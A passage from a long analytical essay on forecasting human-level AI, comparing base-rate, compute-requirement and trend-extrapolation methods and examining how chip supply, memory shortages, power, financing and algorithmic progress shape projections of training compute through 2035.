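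A slowdown in compute delays a pathway only if compute is the last requirement to be met. Brain emulation might have enough computing power decades before anyone can scan a brain well enough, and then a slowdown of a few years would change nothing. A slowdown would affect deep learning more if data are plentiful than if a shortage of data is the main obstacle.

### Base rates counted in years

Forecasters can also ask how often ambitious research succeeds, instead of estimating a requirement. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of an event when all one knows is how often it has happened so far. Davidson counts each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

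The trouble is that the rule starts from a 50% chance on the first trial. Anyone applying it in 1956 would have expected artificial general intelligence within ten years with a probability of 91%. Davidson let the user choose a lower starting chance. The probability of success on the next trial is then:

1 / (N + f/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and f is the number of failed trials so far. The number v controls how fast failures reduce the estimate. For example, if the chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/600 with v = 0.1, to 1/150 with v = 1 and to 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

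The MTAIR team planned a simpler version, which is the same formula with v = 1:

yearly chance = 1 / (Y + m)

Y is the number of years people have pursued HLMI without success. The number m represents how hard the task looked at the outset, and the team chose it so that the chance of success passes 50% after the time one would expect from past cases.

In their example of ambitious scientific projects, nuclear energy took about 8 years of serious effort, the internet took 30, and cancer remains uncured after 50. That is two successes in 88 years, or one per 44 years, so m = 44. Counting from 1956, Y was 66 in 2022, so the chance for that year was 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9%.

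The example for transformations of all human work has to use economic growth, because tens of thousands of years passed before the agricultural revolution. The team estimated that the world economy doubled about six times before that revolution and eight times between it and the industrial revolution. Two transformations in fourteen doublings gives a chance of about 14% per doubling. If the economy grows by 3% a year, that is about 0.7% per year, or one transformation in 143 years, so m = 143. Counting from 1840, around when the industrial revolution ended, the chance for 2022 was 1/325, or 0.3%.

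Neither calculation uses compute at all. For 2027 the two chances are 0.87% and 0.30%, however many chips the world makes by then.

### Base rates counted in doublings

A year in which AI developers double their compute several times might be worth more than a year in which they don't. For users who believe that hardware is the main driver of algorithmic progress, the MTAIR team therefore repeated the calculation with doublings of compute in place of years:

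chance per doubling = 1 / (C + n)

C is the number of times the available compute has doubled since the pursuit of HLMI began. The number n plays the same role as m, so the chance of success passes 50% after the number of doublings we would expect from past cases. Past efforts such as the pursuit of nuclear energy were not measured in doublings of compute, so to choose n, the forecaster has to judge how many years of ordinary technical progress one doubling is equivalent to.

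For transformations of all human work, the team replaced economic doublings after the industrial revolution with doublings of compute. They admitted that this might look absurd, but defended it by saying that each transformation has a main input. That input was arguably population for the agricultural revolution and the size of the economy for the industrial revolution, and it might be compute for HLMI.

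Davidson counted a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. He started from the amount one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Together these amount to about 59 doublings of compute. For 2036 he assumed the price would fall another hundredfold and the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion, adding about 11 or 21 doublings.

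With Davidson's central assumptions about difficulty, switching from the lower spending forecast to the higher one nearly doubles the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, from 7% to 13%. The version of his method that counts calendar years gives 4.2% with either forecast.

Davidson took the price projection and the $100 billion figure from a draft of Cotra's report. When he counted trials in compute, semi-informative priors therefore shared some figures with biological anchors, even though biological anchors is an inside view and semi-informative priors is an outside view. He also tried setting the starting chance from estimates of the compute in a human lifetime and in evolution, so the two methods also overlap in their estimates of how much compute is required. He gave the compute version only a third of the weight in his overall forecast, which limits how much an error in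 Cotra's draft could change that forecast.

### Trends over years or over compute

In MTAIR's extrapolation method, HLMI arrives when machines have automated 100% of work, or when enough subfields of AI have reached human level. By default, the method extrapolates the trend over calendar years. For users who think hardware drives algorithms, it extrapolates over the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute brings the same amount of progress.

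As long as compute grows at a steady rate, the two versions give the same date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 beside the time horizon of its models. On a logarithmic scale, both are close to straight lines with nearly the same slope. A forecaster with only these data cannot tell whether time horizons rise with calendar time or with compute.

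Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a similar slope in both families. Compute explained about 91% of the variation that remained after adjusting for baseline differences between families and between tests. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less after correcting for how efficiently their developers had used compute.

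This is fairly good evidence that time horizons depend on compute, although it covers only two families and many of the time horizons were estimated from other tests. If it is right, anyone who extends the trend over calendar years is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that compute will keep growing at the old rate. If compute instead follows OpenAI's own spending forecast, under which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay grows from four years to seven because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Both delays include slower progress in algorithms, which depends on compute in their model.

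The AI Futures Project combines this method with the compute-based one in a model that predicts, among other things, when AI could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model uses time horizons, rather than estimates based on the brain, to estimate the effective compute this would require, then projects when developers will have that much. The project warns that limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow the growth of compute and bend the time-horizon trend downwards.

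### What experts assume about compute

Surveys usually ask for a date, not for the growth of compute behind it. However, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, asked how long the exponential growth in the compute behind AI milestones would continue, and how much faster research would go if every researcher had unlimited compute. An expert with a view on both questions implicitly has most of a compute-based forecast.

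Others use the models directly. Epoch AI thought most of the judgment forecasts in its review probably took an inside view based on recent progress and trends in research inputs. The forecasting team Samotsvety moved its dates earlier, and a large factor seems to have been its shift from outside-view models towards inside-view ones. That shift would have made its forecast depend more on the projection of compute, although the forecast was still a judgment.

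There is a good reason so many people use the same projection. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal", because they follow from the economics of hardware. Leaving them out would make forecasts more independent but probably worse, since compute is one of the better-measured quantities in the field.

### One slowdown in three formulas

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have tripled the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year. (Astral Codex Ten gives similar figures from Epoch AI's data, 3.6-fold and threefold.) Now suppose the growth of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.1-fold a year, while algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

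In the requirement method, suppose effective compute is three orders of magnitude short of what HLMI needs. At the old rates, compute contributes 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms 0.48, so the gap closes in 3/1.13 = 2.7 years. After the slowdown, compute contributes only 0.33, and the gap closes in 3/0.80 = 3.7 years. Compute's contribution roughly halves, but the wait grows by only 41% because algorithms supplied over two-fifths of the earlier growth and have not slowed.

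To illustrate the base-rate method, we can set C + n to 60. Compute that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles 2.17 times a year, so the yearly chance is about 2.17/60, or 3.6%. After the slowdown, compute doubles 1.08 times a year and the chance is 1.8%. Davidson's published results imply a C + n of about 145 for his central case in 2020, which would make both chances smaller but leave the second at half the first.

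In the extrapolation method, a trend that is linear in the logarithm of compute takes twice as long to reach any level.

| Calculation | Before the slowdown | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement three orders of magnitude away, algorithms improving | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Requirement three orders of magnitude away, no allowance for algorithms | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Base rate in doublings, C + n = 60: yearly chance | 3.6% | 1.8% |
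| Same base rate: time until the chance reaches 50% | 27 years | 54 years |
| Base rate in calendar years, m = 44: chance in 2027 | 0.87% | 0.87% |
| Trend in log compute that was five years from the human level | 5 years | 10 years |
| Trend in calendar years that was five years from the human level | 5 years | 5 years |

Under the slowdown, every forecast that uses compute moves later, by one year in the first row and by 27 years in the fourth. The difference comes partly from the formulas and partly from how far away HLMI already was. An anchor ten orders of magnitude away would move from 8.8 years to 12.4, so a slowdown also spreads the anchors further apart in time. MTAIR's evolutionary pathway resembles the second row, because its requirement includes a fixed speed-up for human engineering but no yearly allowance for better algorithms.

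The calendar-year base rate depends least on the compute projection, followed by pathways limited by something other than compute, such as brain emulation if scanning is the obstacle. Among the calculations that use compute, the requirement method with improving algorithms is affected least. Judgment forecasts are hard to rank because an expert may rely on a compute model without saying so, which makes the forecast as dependent on the projection as the model is.

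The slowdown doesn't change a calendar-year forecast, but it can make it wrong. If progress depends on compute, the calendar-year trend in the last row will be five years too early. The base rate has a milder form of the same problem. Davidson advises giving the calendar version more weight if the user's starting chance already allowed for fast growth in compute, but that user's forecast then still depends on the compute projection through the starting chance.

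An error about compute can also shift the methods' forecasts in opposite directions. If forecasters have the growth rate right but have overestimated the largest existing training run by a factor of ten, the requirement is further away than they thought, and the first calculation in the table should have given a date about eleven months later. In the base-rate method, the same correction means fewer failed trials, so C falls by 3.3 and the yearly chance rises from 3.6% to 3.8%.

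A forecaster can use these differences in exposure to estimate the correlation r between two methods. Suppose each method has a standard deviation of 10 years, and uncertainty about the growth of compute alone would give each a standard deviation of 8 years. If their other errors are independent, r is (8 × 8)/(10 × 10), or 0.64, and the two methods together count as 1.22 independent forecasts. If uncertainty about compute alone would give one method a standard deviation of 8 years but the other only 3, r is 0.24 and they count as 1.61.

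## How certain is the projection of compute?

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year (90% range four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that trend continued from 2026 to 2035, training compute would grow by a factor of about two million. How plausible this is depends mostly on what has driven the growth so far.

### Chips, spending and time

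Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly, although the rates cover different periods.

Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs, which occupy the same chips for more days. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold growth in spending per day of training. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up, the shares are:

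| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 | 24% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | 0.15 | 20% |
| Spending per day of training | 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 56% |
| Total | 5.2-fold | 0.72 | 100% |

About three-quarters of the growth in compute comes from spending more money, and a quarter from getting more compute per dollar. Epoch AI attributes a larger share, about a third of all scaling since 2018, to longer training runs, but those also cost money.

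Of the sources of growth in training compute, the length of training runs will probably stop growing first. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started a very long run earlier. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaces this source of growth, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would have to spend even more per day.

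Spending on training runs can still grow, but it can't keep growing exponentially for long. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year from a billion dollars in 2027, one run would cost 1% of today's US GDP around 2031 and all of it around 2035. The paper estimated that costs had grown more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but even at that rate a single run would cost as much as today's entire US GDP before 2040.

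Recent data on training runs are scarce because the leading companies no longer publish much about them. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold growth a year since then would imply a run of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database, finds that the cost of the most expensive known run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubled each year. The database covers only some models, so the difference may reflect missing data rather than a slowdown.

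The hardware exists for a training run large enough to match the old trend. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit for comparing computing capacity. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, three months on the whole site would provide 4.7×10²⁷ FLOP. It seems likely that somebody has kept to the trend, or could have, but outsiders can't confirm it.

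The rate for chips is better measured, but it averages over very uneven progress. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66% a year for the improvement in performance per dollar since 2023. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives some support for the average, since Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which also comes to 49% a year over nine years.

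These figures are based on purchase prices and peak speeds, but rental prices can move differently. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. A forecaster who assumed the usual fall in prices would have overestimated how much compute a planned budget could rent that year.

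### Chips and memory

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total rises. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with 20% and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

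The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

An AI chip needs advanced logic to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and packaging that joins the two. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Then memory ran short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three major memory suppliers as effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start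 of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that long-term agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's capacity to make the two main kinds of memory chip (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). Phone makers are being outbid. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 16.5% more in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

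A share of one half leaves AI little room to grow at other buyers' expense. Taking all the rest would double its supply, which would sustain growth of 2.5-fold a year for only nine months. There is more room in logic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, so they could increase their supply about eightfold by outbidding others, enough for more than two years of growth. Better chips would extend both periods by getting more computing out of each wafer, but newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has twice as much as its H200.

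After that, growth requires new factories. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and IDC expects no relief until late 2028. Epoch AI also expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

### Power and sites

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's power capacity grew about threefold a year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12, growth will have slowed slightly to 2.5-fold a year.

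The price of electricity is unlikely to stop the projected growth in compute. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, so its owner could pay far more for power without changing the total much. Getting connected to the grid is harder than paying for power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and sites with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order are much scarcer than land.

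Local opposition to data centres, which reached the ballot in parts of the United States in November 2026, makes such plots scarcer still. Its effect on a long-range forecast depends on whether it delays projects or limits how many sites can open each year. A six-month delay to every project would only shift the whole curve of available compute six months later, but a yearly limit would lower the growth rate, and the loss would compound. Developers can partly avoid this by building elsewhere, as long as other places will accept the data centres.

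There are also limits on how much compute one site can hold. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If nobody builds anything larger first, the doubling time from Colossus 2 to Hyperion will be about eleven months. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so growth in training compute would slow less than growth in the single-site record.

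### Money

The largest cloud companies pay for much of the construction. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and the cash from their operations about 23%. Epoch AI projected that their spending would exceed their operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Oracle's spending had already done so by mid-2026, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. All the companies remained profitable, but to keep up this pace they now have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

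Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is not the immediate obstacle. It cites nearly $50 billion that investors lent for data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. The chip manufacturer Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that support, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

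This is good evidence about 2026 and 2027, but weaker evidence about later years, because $50 billion is only about 5% of what the industry now spends annually. The guarantees also add to the risk that Broadcom and Google, which backs the data centres, already carry. Both earn more when Anthropic uses more of their chips, so if demand for AI disappoints, they lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time.

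Anthropic's own commitments are much larger. In early November 2026 it disclosed $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and a week later raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights.

Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to compute through 2045, but the payment schedule doesn't show that the company expects its spending to keep growing fourfold a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that Anthropic's spending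 had been growing fourfold a year and reached a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. One more year of that growth would bring the rate to about $160 billion, which is more than the average due from late 2027 to 2030.

Anthropic's commitments don't show that it expects a slowdown either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. It can also sign more contracts later. The commitments are best read as a somewhat soft minimum for its spending.

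### The years after 2028

Most of the computing capacity for 2028 will come from sites, factories and contracts that already exist or are being prepared. Forecasters disagree about spending after 2028.

The case for continued fast growth rests on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, and companies that earn this much can order more chips. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the growth in training and data centres appears set to continue through 2030.

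Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter is less confident. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer gain share, fourfold growth in compute would require spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. The newsletter concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects growth in compute to slow but not stop suddenly.

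Whitfill and colleagues based their slowdown scenario on OpenAI's projection, in which compute grows at close to its past rate only until about 2028. They converted the company's spending forecasts into compute by assuming that prices keep falling at their 2018–2025 rate. They took the forecasts from a 2025 press report that ran only to 2030, and assumed that the final year's growth rate would continue after that. OpenAI's plans may have changed since the report, given that it committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, three times what it spent the year before.

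Financial analysts expect spending to level off earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the big cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

Flat spending still buys more compute each year because chips improve. If AI's share of the money in Vanguard's figures stays constant, chips keep improving by 49% a year and nobody retires old ones, the world's stock of compute would grow 2.3-fold in 2027, 1.9-fold in 2028 and about 1.6-fold in 2030. Annual growth would gradually slow toward 49%.

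However, the analysts' record gives little reason to trust their forecasts for 2030. Their consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose by half between January and July, from about $485 billion to $730 billion, so their January forecast was much too low even for the same year.

Compute would level off only if spending stopped growing and chips stopped improving much. Some of the technology forecasters whose views the MTAIR team surveyed expected compute per dollar to plateau after Moore's law ended. The 2026 projections described here don't include such a plateau, but performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, which gives an idea of what one would look like.

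| Training compute after 2028 | Growth per year | Amount in 2035, relative to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 5-fold | 78,000 times |
| Grows as fast as the world's stock did in 2025 | 3-fold | 2,200 times |
| Flat budgets, chips improve at the average rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 16 times |
| Flat budgets, chips improve as slowly as in 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06-fold | 1.5 times |

Compute is fairly predictable over the two years to 2028, compared with the period to 2035. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply it by about 6 by 2028, and fivefold growth would multiply it by 25, so the two projections differ by a factor of four. By 2035, the paths in the table differ by a factor of about 50,000.

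The first two rows probably require an economy that AI has already begun to transform. Extending the old trend to 2035 therefore assumes much of what a forecast of HLMI is meant to estimate. A more careful forecast would make the later growth of compute depend on how capable AI has become by then. Without a boost from AI, an outcome between the second and third rows looks most likely.

### What MTAIR assumed in 2021

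MTAIR's projection has held up in one important respect: the steep rise in AI spending did continue.

The team's ceilings on the budget look worse, especially the 1% of GDP that it allowed only for a government project. Private AI investment is now about 3% of US GDP. That figure covers the whole industry, but a single company could also pass 1% without a government taking over. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 0.15% of US GDP and would pass 1% in 2028 if it kept tripling.

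The assumption that has become least realistic is that a project can always turn its budget into compute at the going price. In 2026, buyers with money had to wait for memory, grid connections and buildings, and their competition pushed rents up. Leaving out the effect of spending on prices was reasonable in 2021, when the largest projects were a small part of the chip market. A version for 2026 would need a limit on how much compute the world can produce in a year, and a delay of about two years between deciding to spend and getting the compute.

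### Is the end of Moore's law a crux?

The physical limits of silicon were central to MTAIR's projection. The ultimate cap, Landauer's limit, is too far off to matter for the next decade or two. An H100 uses roughly 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, and the limit at room temperature is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Even if each operation erased ten thousand bits, chips could become more than twenty thousand times as efficient before reaching the limit.

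The difficulty of shrinking transistors further is a nearer problem, and the industry has already begun to work around it. In I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* (2025), DIGITIMES analyst Tony Huang estimates that the computing power of a given area of silicon rises about 80-fold between the 28-nanometre generation of chips and TSMC's coming A16 generation, or about 320-fold with advanced packaging. On a logarithmic scale, packaging accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Moore's law in MTAIR's sense, progress on flat silicon, therefore has no clear end date, and other methods are gradually replacing it.

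One MTAIR author doubted that the end date of Moore's law was a crux for anybody, and a co-author replied that it could be for people who expect compute per dollar to grow less than a fifth as fast afterwards. Current growth rates suggest that the first author was right about the period when spending is growing quickly, and the co-author about later years. While spending grows 3.5-fold a year, cutting the improvement in chips to a fifth of its present rate would only reduce the annual growth of training compute from 5.2-fold to 3.8-fold. The end date therefore makes little difference to someone who expects HLMI by 2030.

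Once budgets are flat, all growth in compute comes from better chips. If Moore's law then ends five years earlier than expected, developers will have about a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have had. When Moore's law ends is therefore a crux for people who think HLMI will come after the spending boom and that hardware will be the last thing missing. For most others, how long spending keeps growing matters far more, since the first and third rows of the table differ by a factor of nearly 5,000 by 2035.

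## Would slower hardware growth also slow progress in algorithms?

The slowdown in the earlier example halved the growth of compute on a logarithmic scale and left algorithms improving threefold a year, so the wait for three more orders of magnitude of effective compute rose from 2.7 years to 3.7. But progress in algorithms may also depend on hardware. If it slows in the same proportion, to 1.7-fold a year, compute contributes 0.33 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms 0.24, and the wait becomes 5.3 years.

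Forecasters who agree about chips can still disagree about whether slower hardware growth would slow algorithmic progress, so this is a separate shared crux. In MTAIR, the answer determines whether the outside views measure progress in years or in doublings of compute. Models of AI automating research need an assumption about how far extra research labour can replace missing compute. Experts who expect clever ideas to make up for a chip shortage are also assuming an answer, even if they don't state it.

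The link between compute and algorithms also affects how correlated the methods' errors are. In the example, the same slowdown causes a delay about two and a half times as long if algorithms follow compute than if they don't. Suppose algorithms are independent of compute, and shared uncertainty about compute gives each of two methods a standard deviation of 3 years. Suppose also that the methods' other errors are independent of each other, with a standard deviation of 6 years. The correlation r is then 0.2, and the two methods count as 1.67 independent forecasts. If algorithms follow compute, the 3 years become about 7.4, r rises to 0.6, and the two methods count as 1.25 independent forecasts.

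### Why algorithms might need hardware

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of chips. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments take nine-tenths of a developer's research compute and training takes the rest.

Some algorithmic ideas also become useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, a network design that uses only some of its parts for each input, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute stopped growing, developers might never reach the scale at which the next such idea becomes useful.

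Davidson thinks this effect is small. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the 2026 algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. Tested with only 10²⁵ FLOP, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. Compute growth would then account for about a quarter of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. If those numbers are roughly right, this mechanism would leave about three-quarters of algorithmic progress intact even if compute stopped growing. Any larger effect would have to come from the cost of experiments.

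Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better data and better models each improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

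These gains multiply to a 44-fold improvement in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three higher estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or that efficiency rises roughly three- to fourfold a year. Gains that appear only at larger scales could explain part of the difference, though Patel and Han's experiment also left out everything developers do after pretraining.

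Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, rather than to improve efficiency. It did this by keeping long training runs stable and stopping them from running out of memory. Researchers solve these problems because their companies keep buying more chips. If hardware growth slowed, this work would be worth less, but some of the same people could move to work that would still help, such as better data filtering.

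The remaining question is whether more researchers, human or artificial, can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which research output depends on labour L and compute C:

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. As it approaches 0, the formula becomes a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the inputs, so extra labour always helps. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input eventually limits output. With compute fixed, a hundred times as much labour raises output tenfold at ρ = 0, 6.8-fold at ρ = −0.15 and only 1.4-fold at ρ = −2. Small differences in ρ have little effect while labour and compute grow together, but they matter a great deal once AI supplies huge amounts of labour.

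### A model in which algorithms follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecasts of delayed time horizons came up earlier, assume the strongest form of the link. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so AC is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

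Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so algorithms settle at a growth rate λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, both parts of effective compute then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of total compute. Time horizons do too, provided each doubling of effective compute multiplies them by the same factor. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. The adjustment takes only months while compute is growing as fast as it is now.

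The conclusion depends heavily on leaving out research labour, an assumption that also rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. An appendix adds labour using a Cobb–Douglas function and a 2025 estimate that labour has about 67% of the weight at OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

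The weight on labour is itself in dispute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a forecast of when AI will do AI research and development (R&D), puts it between 12% and 35%. The choice changes the answer in the example with the gap of three orders of magnitude:

| Algorithms after compute growth halves | Their progress per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
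| Unaffected | 3-fold | 3.7 years |
| Depend on both, labour has 67% of the weight | 2.1-fold | 4.6 years |
| Depend on both, labour has 24% of the weight | 1.8-fold | 5.1 years |
| Slow in proportion | 1.7-fold | 5.3 years |

The middle rows assume staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. At the higher weight, labour would have to grow 2.3-fold a year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. To make up for the slower growth in training compute as well, labour would have to grow about 5.3-fold a year. Companies cannot hire people that quickly, but they might be able to add AI agents fast enough.

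Whitfill and colleagues tested only part of this theory by comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The comparison shows how time horizons depend on training compute, but not whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute. They call the 30 data points, which cover about four orders of magnitude, consistent with the theory but not decisive. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the predicted delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

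The comparison also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens time horizons about 2.8-fold. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then removed the part due to growth in training compute. The remainder is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The central figure matches other estimates, but the interval is wide enough to fit almost any view of how fast algorithms are improving.

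### Time horizons since 2024

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that they now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

This is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. For that to hold at the new pace of time-horizon growth, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year, their equation for algorithmic progress implies that algorithms improved about 32-fold a year at the new pace.

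Algorithms in the ordinary sense seem unlikely to have improved that fast. Around 2024, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined. The acceleration came at about the time of this change and the arrival of models that spend more compute reasoning before they answer. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is consistent with the gain coming partly from training on particular kinds of task.

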